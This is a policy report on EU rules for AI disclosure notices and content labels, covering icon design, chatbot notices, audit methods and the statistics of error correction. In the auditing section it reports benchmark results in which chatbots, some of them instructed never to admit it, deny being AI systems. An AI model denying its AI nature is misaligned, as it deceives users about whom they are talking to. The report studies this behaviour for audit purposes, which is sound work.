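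The signatories of Section 1 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI (which makes Grok), Midjourney, Adobe, Runway and TikTok were not on the November list. The signatories of Section 2 are more varied and include Lufthansa, the jeweller Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania, the European Court of Auditors, and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites. The total makes support look somewhat broader than it is, because 14 entries are local offices of two advertising networks, McCann and Universal Media.

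A signature is only a promise to follow the Code, which does not cover the duties to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot or to disclose emotion recognition. A company that has not signed may still follow the law. In the 2026 check, files from Grok, Adobe and Runway contained C2PA metadata, although the makers of these services had not signed.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* says enforcement will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. Companies that have not signed must show that their own measures are adequate, and the Commission expects national authorities to assess them individually. This should give companies a reason to sign, but individual assessments are far more work for the authorities, some of which may barely exist yet. If they start with the signatories because those are easier to check, they will repeat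 New York's mistake of examining mainly the companies that came forward.

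## What makes a notice easy to see and understand?

People are most likely to notice and understand an AI notice if it uses a few plain words and appears where they are already looking. The EU's official advice mostly follows this principle, but it makes the most informative words on the EU's own labels optional. Deciding how many things to label is harder, because people will probably learn to ignore labels if every use of AI needs one, but may assume everything unlabeled is genuine if only a few uses do.

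### The form the Guidelines expect

Article 50 requires notices to be "clear and distinguishable" and to reach people no later than their first contact with the system or the content. The European Commission takes "clear" to mean noticeable, easy to understand and accessible, including to people with disabilities. A notice is "distinguishable" if people can easily tell it apart from other information and its surroundings. A notice that people could easily miss in normal use, such as a sentence in a manual or behind several menus, does not meet the standard.

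For a chatbot, the Commission suggests a plain sentence such as "You are interacting with an AI system", preferably near the box where the user types. A telephone service can play a spoken version at the start of the call. A distinctive tone may help people with poor eyesight, but it is not enough by itself. If children may use the service, they must be able to understand the notice too.

The Guidelines list several methods that are insufficient on their own:

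- a statement in the terms and conditions or the documentation;
- a machine-readable mark that users can't perceive;
- a vague word such as "assistant", or a human-like character that may mislead users;
- a general line such as "Services on this website use AI";
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind most chatbots).

Most of these notices fail early in the disclosure chain. Few people open the terms and conditions, and a customer who sees the word "assistant" may well think it means a shop assistant. The site-wide line fails later, because people may notice and understand it but still not know whether the reply on their screen came from a machine.

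### One notice or repeated reminders

One prominent notice at the start is usually enough for a chatbot, but the Commission thinks reminders are probably needed in riskier settings. These include AI companions, services that children or elderly people use, and conversations about health, money or legal problems. Providers must also design the system to identify itself whenever a user asks what it is or seems confused about it.

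Those reminders could cause the "banner blindness" that providers should avoid under paragraph 39 of the Guidelines. To address this, the Commission says only that providers should fit the notices to the context and the audience, and it sets no interval between reminders.

New York's three-hour interval between AI companion reminders is easy for a regulator to check, but a reminder may arrive when the user has no use for it. A provider could instead show reminders in response to what the user says, for example when someone asks a companion chatbot whether to stop taking a medicine. Users would see fewer reminders, at moments when they could act on them. This seems better if the system can reliably recognise such moments, though nobody appears to have tested the two approaches against each other.

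### The EU icons and where they go

The Code of Practice of June 2026 sets more precise rules for labels on deepfakes and public-interest text. Signatories can use one of three free EU icons or design an equivalent label, but the label's main element must be the capital letters "AI". The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* explains when to use each icon.

| Icon | When to use it | Example |
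|---|---|---|
| "AI" | AI was involved, or the publisher wants to add its own text | A deepfake video with the words "voices generated with" before the icon |
| "AI" with "GENERATED" | AI made everything and people contributed only the prompt | An entirely AI-made video of a politician |
| "AI" with "MODIFIED" | AI altered human-made content and turned it into a deepfake or a public-interest text | A photograph of an empty flat to which AI has added furniture |

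None of the icons indicates whether the content is true, a distinction that gives *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026) its title.

Europeans will not always see the same AI sign. "AI" is an English abbreviation, which becomes IA in French, KI in German and UI in Slovenian. Signatories keep the English letters unless a national language law prevents it. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, presents a set of icons in Slovenian but says companies may use other clear and recognisable labels instead.

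Placement details vary by medium, but the general rule is that people should notice and recognise the label immediately under normal conditions, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Signatories to the code embed the label in the content unless an overlay in the app or website serves the same purpose.

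| Content | Where the label goes | When people see or hear it |
|---|---|---|
| Image | On the picture, clear of other overlays, for example in the top right corner | As soon as the picture appears |
| Video | On the picture, as for images | At the start, after interruptions such as advertising breaks and, where possible, at regular intervals |
| Audio | In a short spoken disclaimer, with a visual label if there is a screen | At the start and, in long or live recordings, again at intervals where appropriate |
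| Text | At the top, near the headline or in a note at the beginning | Before they start reading |

Labels in video and audio are repeated for people who join late or see or hear only a clip. Labels on text are not repeated, so their position matters more. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, quotes a practitioner's guide that says a disclosure in the footer comes too late to count as "first exposure". The rules are looser for evidently artistic or fictional works. Filmmakers can disclose deepfakes in the credits, and galleries can do so in the exhibition leaflet or on the entrance ticket.

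### Tests of the icons

The Commission tested the icons on users and found that performance improved "across all measures" when a text label such as "modified" accompanied the basic icon. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports only an improvement in recognition. According to the Code, the tests took place in several member states and measured trust, how authentic the content seemed, and whether people noticed, recognised and understood the icon. Every design scored well for noticeability, but the versions with text were significantly more noticeable and clearer.

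The drafters promised to publish the findings and the method, but by early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have published them. The number of participants, the scores and the size of the improvement are therefore not public.

The missing details matter because participants would probably notice an icon if it was the only thing on the screen, whereas people can overlook a label on a real post, as Wittenberg and colleagues found. The trust measure is also ambiguous, because an icon that made people trust a deepfake more would have failed. Adding a word plausibly helps, but the claim that people easily notice every version deserves less confidence until the European Commission publishes the method. The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, so better evidence could still change the design.

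Research on the EU's organic food logo, a green leaf without words, supports adding text. *Enhancing Sustainability Label Effectiveness Through Logo Design Modification* (Hartmann, 2025), a study of about 500 Germans, tested versions with an added word. The University of Bonn reports that almost 90% of participants recognised the leaf as an organic mark when it came with "BIO" or "ECO", compared with under 70% for the original. Adding "EU-certified" had no extra effect. The leaf had been on European food since 2010, so a company can't count on people eventually learning what an unfamiliar symbol means.

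The sparkle symbol that many AI products use is even less clear. Friedman (2026), in *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling*, a designer's reading of the rules, points out that it often marks an AI-powered feature rather than something AI has made. He recommends pairing any icon with plain text such as "AI-generated". The basic EU icon may have a milder form of this problem, since two letters in the corner of a video could look like a button for an AI tool.

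### Why the extra words are optional

The first draft of the Code, published in December 2025, distinguished AI-generated content from content that AI had only helped to make. Miotto and Helberger, two Dutch media researchers, welcomed the distinction in their comments on the draft because people who see only "AI-generated" may assume that AI did everything, as readers in the headline experiments apparently did. In March 2026 the European Commission announced that the second draft had replaced the distinction with a more flexible approach. The final Code restored it in a weaker form, by giving signatories the option of using the words "generated" and "modified".

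PPC Land reports the law firm Bird & Bird's explanation that compulsory wording might have weakened some publishers' claims to own their material, because copyright protects only works with a human author and "generated" could imply that there wasn't one. A publisher that worries about this, or about readers' trust, has a reason to choose "modified" or the basic icon even when "generated" would be more accurate.

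A longer label is not necessarily better. Miotto and Helberger cite research in which people preferred detailed disclosures but trusted the content less after reading them. They also cite evidence that people who receive too much information may ignore warnings altogether.

The Code's solution is a second layer of information. People might tap the icon to learn, for instance, that AI has altered a face. Few are likely to do so, since hardly any website visitors open the detailed cookie settings. The icon itself should therefore include the word "modified", and the second layer should hold only details that most viewers don't need.

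### Lessons from privacy notices

European regulators came to expect consent banners to make refusing as easy as accepting. An AI notice has no refuse button, so that lesson doesn't apply directly, but a company can still draw attention away from the notice with something more conspicuous. For example, most customers will look at a large photograph of a smiling employee in a chat window rather than the letters "AI" in pale grey underneath.

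The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on social media sort deceptive design techniques into six groups, including "overloading" people with requests or information and leaving them "in the dark" with hidden or ambiguous information. The guidelines concern personal data and do not govern AI notices, but a website that put an AI label on every spellchecked paragraph would come close to overloading. A chatbot that calls itself an "assistant" would be a good example of leaving people in the dark.

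Plain language helps, within limits. Bećirović and colleagues started with the eleven standard purposes in the advertising industry's consent framework, each of which has an official description meant to be user-friendly. By one readability formula, the description for creating advertising profiles required the reading level of a third-year university student. The researchers used software to help rewrite it at a seventh-grade level, or about age 12.

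They then collected the first-screen text of 181 cookie banners, identified the purposes each one mentioned, and substituted the plain descriptions. This made the banners easier to read, but it couldn't supply information missing from the originals, many of which used vague phrases such as "assist in our marketing efforts". A good readability score also doesn't prove that a reader has understood the text, because the formulas measure features such as sentence length and uncommon words.

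The plain versions are long. The one on advertising profiles has about 100 words, and all eleven together have nearly 900. A website that used every purpose could have a banner that is easy to understand but that hardly anyone would finish. An AI notice has much less to explain, so plain wording should help it more.

Apple's privacy labels show that a standard format is not enough to make a notice easy to understand. Since 2020, apps in Apple's store have carried a label listing the data they collect. Vrecar's *Why AI Shouldn't Decide What We Share with AI* summarises research in which users did not fully understand these labels because of their complexity, terminology and structure. The labels still influenced whether people were willing to install an app, so some people acted on information they only partly understood.

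App developers fill in the labels themselves, so a label can follow Apple's format exactly and still be wrong. Similarly, an advertiser could put the EU's "AI modified" icon on an entirely synthetic video, and viewers couldn't tell that the label was false.

### Rewriting a weak chatbot notice

Suppose an online shop's chat window shows a photograph of a smiling woman and opens with "Hi, I'm Emma, your assistant! How can I help?" The only mention of AI is a line at the bottom of the website that reads "Services on this website use AI." The shop could improve the notice in six steps.

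1. **Move it.** The shop puts "This chat uses AI" at the top of the chat window, where customers will see it before they type anything.
2. **Make it specific.** "This chat uses AI" could mean that an employee uses software to draft replies. "You are chatting with an AI system, not a person" rules that out.
3. **Remove what contradicts it.** The shop replaces the photograph and the name Emma with "Shop chatbot". The Guidelines do not clearly forbid a human-like character once there is a plain notice, but Calo's evidence suggests that people respond to a face as though someone were there.
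4. **Give people something to do.** The shop adds "To reach our staff, select 'Talk to a person'." The law doesn't require this, but it lets customers act on what the notice tells them.
5. **Keep a short reminder in view.** A small "AI chatbot" label stays beside the typing box, in a strong contrast and in a form that screen-reading software can detect. It helps customers who skipped the opening message or come back after a break.
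6. **Repeat the full sentence only when there is a reason.** Good occasions are when a customer asks whether the chatbot is human, starts a complaint, or returns to the chatbot after talking to an employee.

The finished notice reads: "You are chatting with an AI system, not a person. To reach our staff, select 'Talk to a person'." It has 19 words and no technical terms.

The first two steps cost almost nothing and correct the clearest faults under the Guidelines. The shop is more likely to resist the third and fourth, because staff are expensive and field experiments have found that customers respond less to a chatbot that identifies itself. The shop also shouldn't assume the new wording works. Irfan complains that companies treat a label as finished once it exists somewhere. The shop could test the wording by asking a few hundred customers, after they close the chat, whether they had been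 dealing with a person or a machine.

### Labelling everything or labelling less

Companies often object that more notices will only tire users. Fnac used this argument to defend not asking for consent, and it suits any business that would rather not give notice. Still, the evidence on habituation and information overload gives the objection some support.

One reply is that the law can require labels in fewer cases. Article 50 already leaves out what Friedman calls "the vast majority of AI-assisted work". Under the Guidelines, an advertisement that puts a real car in front of an AI-made landscape needs no label, as long as it is unlikely to mislead people about the car. An AI picture needs a label if it makes a product look better than it is. But companies may label more than the law requires. Friedman reports that some law firms recommend labelling realistic AI illustrations as a precaution.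 This protects the client but makes everyone else's labels slightly less informative.

Another reply is that uniform labels are less tiring, because people need to learn only one sign. Labels in Europe are not yet uniform. *Drowning in AI Slop* found that label designs differed substantially between Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. PPC Land warns that even a single brand may end up with several different labels if each of its agencies designs its own.

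If notices all look the same, people may also stop noticing them sooner, as happened with security warnings. The Code requires the letters "AI" but lets size, colour and typeface vary. This may be a sensible compromise, but it is untested.

Labelling fewer posts would make each label more informative, but people could infer less from a missing one. Suppose someone scrolls through 200 posts, and AI helped make 80 of them, including 10 deepfakes. If all 80 have a label, only one label in eight marks a deepfake, and the viewer will soon stop looking at the labels. If only the deepfakes have one, every label matters, but AI also helped make 70 of the 190 unlabelled posts. A viewer who assumes that unlabelled posts were made without AI would be wrong about 37% of them.

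*Drowning in AI Slop* cites research in which users would have preferred labels on all AI content on social media, but wanting labels doesn't mean they will read them. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026) argue in *Understanding AI transparency* that the right design for a notice depends on its purpose. A simple label may be enough to tell people that AI was involved, if they notice it. To judge a news report, they need more information, such as how the publisher used AI and what editorial standards it applied.

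If the purpose is to stop people from being deceived, the narrower approach seems better, because the 70 harmless posts in the example deceive hardly anyone about anything important. But it works only if the deepfakes are labelled. *Drowning in AI Slop* found that platforms had labelled only 33% of the posts that experts identified as deepfakes on sensitive subjects. At that rate, about seven of the ten deepfakes in the example would look like ordinary posts unless someone else labelled them. Finding and labelling those seven would protect viewers more than labelling the 70 harmless posts.

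## How can AI notices be audited?

An auditor can check whether a company shows an AI notice, or whether the notice leaves people better informed. A company can pass the first check and fail the second if, for example, its chatbot opens with a correctly placed notice that most customers misread.

Checking that a notice is present is the easier of the two, although the auditor first has to know that AI is involved.

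### Test conversations with chatbots

A fixed script lets auditors compare one chatbot with another. Once they know that an AI system is answering, they could proceed as follows:

1. Open the chat on a phone and on a computer, and take a screenshot before typing anything. Note the wording and position of any notice, and whether screen-reading software reads it out.
2. Ask something ordinary, such as when a parcel will arrive, and note whether the notice stays in view.
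3. Ask whether the chatbot is human and save the full answer. Start a new session for each version of the question, so that earlier answers don't affect later ones.
4. Ask again after 5, 10 and 20 exchanges.
5. If the law requires reminders, keep the session open past the interval (three hours for AI companions in New York) and log when each one appears.
6. Come back the next day and check whether the opening notice appears again.

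The third step needs many versions of the question. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from British government researchers, asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to a machine. Only 31% of the 3,152 replies were direct questions. Others were questions about the speaker's life ("Are you married?") or proposals for a video call. When the researchers put the direct questions to 17 text models, the wording explained 26% of the variation in disclosure, while the choice of model explained 18%. A script with a single question could therefore make a chatbot look much more honest, or less honest, than it is.

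A short audit can also miss false answers by chance. A chatbot that denies being an AI 5% of the time has about a 77% chance of answering five questions without a false denial (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). With 60 questions, that chance falls to about 5%.

Auditors also need written rules for judging the answers. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a chatbot must disclose that it is an AI when a user asks directly or steps out of a role-play to check, but not when a user asks "Are you my girlfriend?" or how many cats it has. The European Commission's Guidelines also require disclosure when a user seems confused, which may well include a user who asks about the chatbot's cats.

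An audit's result can depend on how the answers are graded. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) accepts "I don't have personal experiences" as disclosure, whereas *RealityTest* accepts only a clear statement that the speaker is an AI. The stricter rule suits a legal audit better, since customers shouldn't have to infer from a hint that they are talking to an AI. *RealityTest* used an AI model to grade the answers and checked its grades against human grades for 305 answers. Any automated audit should include such a check.

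Long sessions are worth the trouble because a chatbot that admits to being an AI at the start may not do so later. In *RealityTest*, the same model could become more or less likely to disclose after 20 exchanges, depending on the scenario. Auditors should also test the shop's chatbot rather than the model behind it, because the shop's instructions can change whether it discloses. When *RealityTest* added an instruction never to admit to being an AI, even the best models disclosed in only 3 to 27% of cases.

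### Labels on pictures and videos

Other auditors can copy the upload test in *Drowning in AI Slop*. The researchers used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. They ran four free checking tools on the files and found machine-readable signals in 15 of them. They then posted the files to platforms from an empty account with standard settings. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads.

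The researchers also downloaded the posts where they could and checked them again. Most of the original signals had disappeared, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own tools can detect. If someone had saved one of these files and posted it elsewhere, the next platform would have had fewer signals to check.

A regular audit could improve on this test in several ways:

- Upload real photographs as well. Otherwise a platform that labelled everything would get a perfect score.
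- Upload cropped, compressed and screenshotted copies, because people often share pictures in these forms.
- Repost each file on the same platform, then download it and post it on another.
- Record where the label appears. Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in the description, one or two clicks away.
- Spread the uploads over several accounts and weeks. The researchers acknowledge that using one account for a short time may have affected their results.

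The upload test measures only what platforms do. To audit the provider of an image generator, an auditor should generate an image, check it for the mark, and then try to detect the mark with publicly available tools.

To audit a deployer, such as an advertising agency or a news site, an auditor starts with published work and asks for records of how the company made it. For an unlabelled article on public health, the records should show who reviewed the text and what they checked. Judging the work by eye is a poor substitute for these records. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, experienced reviewers found no clear signs of AI in five posts that had an AI label from the platform.

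### Emotion recognition and biometric systems

A visitor can photograph the signs in a shop but can't tell whether the shop needs an AI notice. A camera that estimates customers' ages can look exactly like a security camera, and the analysis may happen days later on a recording.

An inspector should arrive unannounced and use every public entrance, because the Guidelines give the example of a notice at each one. People must be able to read the notice before the camera records them, and it must work for children and people with disabilities if they are among the visitors. In a computer game or an app, the inspector would start as a new user and note what appears before the camera switches on.

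The rest of the audit depends on company records. The contract with the supplier shows what the software can do, and the software's settings and logs show which functions the company used and when. If age estimation started on 1 March and the sign went up on 20 March, the shop gave no notice for 19 days. Auditors also need the logs because a manager can switch off a function when an inspector walks in.

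Only an authority can demand such records, using its powers under the AI Act and the EU's general regulation on product checks. Researchers and campaigners can still compare the signs with what suppliers advertise and complain to the authority if something looks wrong.

### Why software struggles to judge design

Auditors can't hold thousands of conversations or inspect thousands of labels by hand, so they will want software to do some of the work. Research on consent banners shows that automated auditing can work badly. Soe, Santos and Slavkovik (2022), in *Automated detection of dark patterns in cookie banners*, used descriptions of the banners on 300 news websites. Two reviewers had visited each site and independently noted whether its banner used any of five types of dark pattern.

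The researchers trained software on two thirds of the sites and tested it on the rest. For each type of dark pattern, the software predicted whether neither, one or both reviewers had seen it. The predictions were right 50 to 72% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

The highest score was for nagging, but even a program that always answered "no nagging" would have been right about 76% of the time, because neither reviewer saw nagging on 229 of the 300 banners.

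The software was also trained on the judgments of two reviewers who disagreed. They never agreed that a banner used "sneaking", which means hiding or delaying relevant information, although one or the other saw it on 114 banners. Soe and colleagues think detection is difficult for AI because it is difficult for people.

Each way of describing a banner to a computer also has a drawback. A screenshot can't show that the banner keeps coming back, and the text alone doesn't include the colours. A list of features can cover both, but it often has to be filled in by a person, who might as well look for the dark pattern directly. Soe and colleagues recommend clearer definitions and combining software with human judgement.

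Software has improved since, but Grossman and colleagues report that most automated tools for banners often score below 65% on standard performance measures. One exception finds banners almost perfectly but can't classify them by type. Software will probably also be better at finding AI notices than at judging them. It can search a chat window for the words "AI system" quite reliably, but deciding whether a customer could easily overlook them takes the kind of judgment on which Soe's reviewers disagreed.

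### Correcting the observed rate

Auditors can correct a detector's count of breaches for its errors if they know its sensitivity (the share of real breaches it flags) and its specificity (the share of lawful notices it passes).

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 checks 1,000 chatbots and flags 300 of them. Those 300 are a mixture of real breaches and false alarms:

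observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.80, or about 31%. The correction is small because the detector misses about 47 breaches and wrongly flags about 34 lawful chatbots, and these errors almost cancel out.

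To find a detector's sensitivity and specificity, auditors check a sample by hand and compare their results with the detector's. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used 164 hand-checked pairs of review comments to test software that looked for similar ones. The software found 61 of the 70 similar pairs and rejected 91 of the other 94, for a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97. Such small samples leave these figures uncertain, so the researchers recalculated their results 10,000 times with randomly redrawn data and reported a range.

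The formula is unreliable when the detector is inaccurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55, the denominator is only 0.10, so one extra percentage point in the observed rate adds ten points to the corrected rate.

A detector that flags nothing is no use either. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents that handle transactions, describes a check that reported no defects in one set of cases, which left nothing to correct. The study estimates that if a check with such low sensitivity flags one case in ten, the true rate could be between 29% and 56%. An audit that reports "no breaches found" should therefore show that its detector can find known breaches.

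### False alarms when breaches are rare

Now suppose that only 2% of the 1,000 chatbots are in breach and the detector is as good as before.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In breach | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Lawful | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

About three in four flags are false alarms (49 ÷ 66 ≈ 74%), compared with about one in nine when 31% of the chatbots were in breach. The detector is no worse, but it now checks far more lawful chatbots that it could wrongly flag.

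The formula still recovers the true rate of 2% from the observed 6.6%, but it can't identify which 17 of the 66 flagged companies broke the law. A regulator that fined all of them would punish 49 innocent companies. A flag may justify writing to the company for an explanation, but a person should check the evidence before the regulator imposes a fine.

Software still saves a great deal of work. If each check takes ten minutes, a person can review the 66 flagged chatbots in 11 hours, while reviewing all 1,000 would take 167 hours. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the chatbots that passed, to find out what the detector misses.

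To estimate a low violation rate, auditors need a very accurate figure for specificity. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that false alarms dominate the error when violations are rare. If the auditors in this example believed that specificity was 0.97 instead of 0.95, they would put the true rate at 4.4%. If they believed it was 0.93, the formula would give a negative rate. The study also warns against estimating error rates from convenient examples. A detector that does well on large English-language shops may do much worse on small Greek ones.

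### Testing whether a notice informs people

None of these procedures shows whether anyone learns anything from a notice. Irfan wants regulators to require independent tests of labels, and proposes three measures:

- comprehension: the share of users who can accurately explain in plain language what the label means;
- false reassurance: how often people wrongly infer that unlabelled content is genuine, or that labelled content is harmless;
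- accessibility: whether the label works with screen readers, at ordinary text sizes and without relying on colour.

He argues that a label should not count as effective transparency unless people can be shown to understand it, but he doesn't set a pass mark or describe an experiment. His measures also need a comparison with people who saw no label.

Users' awareness that they talked to a chatbot is not enough, on its own, to show that an AI label worked. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 99% of the people who saw a label before a chat knew afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot, but so did 98% of those who saw no label. Memory of the label is also unreliable alone, since 29.5% of the people who had seen no label said they remembered one.

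A test of AI labels in a social media feed could work like this:

1. Recruit people who resemble the platform's users, including some who use screen readers, and don't tell them that the study is about labels.
2. Randomly assign half of them to a feed with the platform's real labels and half to the same feed without labels. Both feeds include real photographs and some AI pictures that the platform has failed to label.
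3. Publish the questions and the pass marks before anyone takes part.
4. Let people scroll as usual, then ask which of several pictures AI had made. Both groups can answer this, whereas only people who have seen the label can explain it.
5. Ask the group with labels to explain them in their own words, and have two people grade the answers without knowing which platform is being tested.
6. Question half of each group on the first day and the other half after four weeks. Anyone questioned on the first day would look out for labels from then on.

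The results might look like this (all the figures are invented):

| Measure | First day: labels / no labels | After four weeks: labels / no labels | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises a labelled picture as AI-made | 75% / 40% | 58% / 42% | At least 25 points higher with labels |
| Takes an unlabelled AI picture for a real photograph | 57% / 54% | 61% / 53% | At most 5 points higher with labels |

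The label passes both measures on the first day but fails both after four weeks. A company that tested it only once, on people who had never seen it, would have reported a success.

The pass marks are a matter of judgement, and a regulator could reasonably set a higher one for political deepfakes than for advertisements. They should also apply separately to people who use screen readers, because the overall average will hardly change if 5% of participants can't perceive the label at all.

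In the EU, a company can't withhold a legally required notice from real customers to create a control group. The test therefore needs volunteers who use either a copy of the service or a browser extension that hides the labels, like the one American researchers used to replace consent banners. The organisers should tell participants afterwards which pictures were fake.

An audit needs large groups to detect small effects. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error for comparing two groups on a yes-or-no question can reach about six percentage points, which is too wide to check a limit of five. With 2,000 in each group, the margin is at most about three points, so the four-group test above would need about 8,000 people.

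### Who should run the audits and pay for them?

At EUR 10 a person, that test would cost EUR 80,000 in payments to participants alone, which a large platform can afford but a shop with one chatbot can't. Law firm Clifford Chance's *Making AI transparency work* warned that the testing and monitoring duties in the draft Code of Practice could be hard to scale for small providers. The concern is fair, but many small firms buy the same chatbot window or use the same EU icon, so one test of the shared design could serve all of them. Each firm would then need only a cheap check that it had installed the notice properly.

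For now, companies will do much of the testing themselves. Signatories of the final Code promise to test their marking and detection tools before putting a system on the market, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that no widely accepted benchmarks exist yet, so providers will start with their own methods. Two companies could therefore both report 95% detection even if one tested on much harder files.

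A test isn't independent just because an outside auditor runs it. New York's hiring law requires an outside auditor, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and some employers haven't published the results. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) cites earlier research warning that the independence of the auditors who check the EU's largest platforms under the Digital Services Act remains unclear.

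A better arrangement would be for companies to fund audits through a fee that rises with their size, and for the regulator to choose the auditor and publish every result. Companies then couldn't pick a lenient auditor or hide a bad report.

### Unpredictable samples and access to data

Companies will do better on tests they can predict. *RealityTest* has published its written questions, which helps other researchers but also lets a developer train a chatbot to answer those questions. Auditors should keep some questions private. If a chatbot does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer has probably prepared it for the test.

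Auditors should choose some companies at random and others because of complaints or high risk. The random sample shows how common breaches are, and the targeted sample finds more of them, but combining the two would exaggerate the overall rate. Auditors should visit at irregular times, from ordinary accounts and from several countries. Some European websites change their consent banner for visitors from New York, and a company could similarly change its AI notice for a connection it knows belongs to an auditor.

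A company could cheat on a comprehension test by giving the auditor a version with a larger label than its customers see, so the auditor should copy the live service without warning the company. Irfan would also repeat the test whenever a platform redesigns its feed, because a new layout or typeface can make a visible label easy to miss.

Outside researchers could do some of the auditing if they had the data. Under the Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can ask very large platforms and search engines for data to study risks to society. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the official research tools give a "partial and distorted view" of what users see, with some posts missing or delayed.

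The tools also leave out AI labels, so *Drowning in AI Slop* had to collect its 10,722 posts by automated browsing. The EU's public database of moderation decisions didn't help, because it can't be filtered for labelling. Platforms could fix much of this by including in each post's data whether it has an AI label, who applied the label and when. That still wouldn't cover shop chatbots or cameras in museums, because the right to request data applies only to the largest platforms and search engines.

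## What could replace or support a notice that users must read?

Software, competitors and regulators can do some of the work that a notice leaves to a busy reader. The law can also give readers a right along with the notice, or limit the practice that the notice describes. These alternatives have worked mostly where a law or a commercial interest gave companies a reason to cooperate. Websites ignored an early browser privacy signal because they faced no consequences for doing so. American food manufacturers, however, cut trans fat sharply around the time they had to print the amount on the packet.

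### Two browser signals that failed

A browser could store its user's privacy preferences and use them to respond to every website on the user's behalf. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, published the first system of this kind, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), in 2002. A website described its data practices in a standard code. The browser compared the code with the user's settings and could block a cookie if the two didn't match.

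Microsoft's Internet Explorer used a shortened version of the code and, by default, blocked third-party cookies that came without one. But it couldn't check whether a code was true, and it ignored any part it didn't recognise, so a meaningless code worked as well as an accurate one. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) found errors in the codes of 11,176 out of 33,139 websites, about a third. Thousands of sites used the same faulty code, which developers had shared as a way to stop the browser blocking their cookies. Google sent an English sentence saying that it was not a P3P policy, and the browser let the cookies through.

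Do Not Track was much simpler. The browser added one line to each request to signal that the user did not want to be tracked. Firefox, Internet Explorer, Safari and Chrome all adopted it in 2011 and 2012, although Klonick writes that no browsers did. It failed because websites had no duty to obey it. A W3C working group argued for years about what counted as tracking and closed in 2019 without finishing the standard. Microsoft had meanwhile given advertisers an excuse to ignore the signal by switching it on by default, since they could then argue that it didn't express the user's choice.

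Do Not Track was meant to save people from reading privacy policies. But a 2013 Californian law required websites only to disclose how they responded to it, so a site could comply by stating in its privacy policy that it ignored Do Not Track.

### A signal that some states enforce

Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, is technically similar to Do Not Track but has legal force in some places. Its founder, Zimmeck, writes in *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU?* that California, Colorado, Connecticut and several other states have adopted it, and that at least 385,000 websites implement it. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle claims by California's attorney general, including that it had ignored the signal.

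Firefox already supports Global Privacy Control, but users of some other browsers have to install an extension. From 1 January 2027, according to iubenda's *Browser-level consent signals*, a Californian law will require the makers of Chrome, Safari, Edge and other widely used browsers to include a built-in opt-out setting. A website's support for the signal doesn't guarantee that it obeys it, however. Researchers would have to test this as they tested reject buttons, by sending the signal and watching what the site does.

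The signal suits American state laws because they generally let companies sell personal data until someone objects. EU law already treats silence as a refusal, so a European who sends the signal only repeats the default, and the website may still show a banner asking for consent. The signal would remove banners only if the law also stopped websites from asking people who had sent it.

Zimmeck wants EU authorities to make that rule for advertising that follows people across websites. He concedes that Global Privacy Control currently can't express consent, but argues that people could give it another way. A Berlin court had already given browser signals some weight in 2023. It held that LinkedIn could not tell users it ignored Do Not Track, because the GDPR allows people to object by automated means.

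### The EU's proposal for a binding signal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a binding EU-wide signal as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. Under the proposed Article 88b, websites would have had to accept a yes or no sent automatically by software, and to respect it once technical standards existed. Websites would have had 24 months to prepare and the larger browser makers 48, according to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying*. Sites might therefore have spent two years ready for signals that some browsers didn't yet send.

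People could still have consented to particular websites and purposes, and media companies would not have had to obey the signal. Another provision, Article 88a, would have moved the cookie rules for personal data into the GDPR and made sites wait six months after a refusal before asking again. A February draft from the Council of the EU (2026) justifies the wait on the grounds that people who are asked at every visit may say yes just to stop the requests.

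The EU's data protection authorities and the consumer organisation BEUC (2026) supported the signal. But on 18 June 2026 the Council removed Article 88b from its working text. According to noyb, Germany, France and Poland had pressed for the removal.

The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October. As Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports, it struck out Article 88a as well and kept the cookie rules in the ePrivacy Directive. It also wants:

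- a closed list of six purposes that need no consent, including measuring a site's audience and measuring advertisements matched only to the page;
- a wait of at least four months before a site may ask again after a refusal.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany thought three months was long enough and wanted exceptions even to that.

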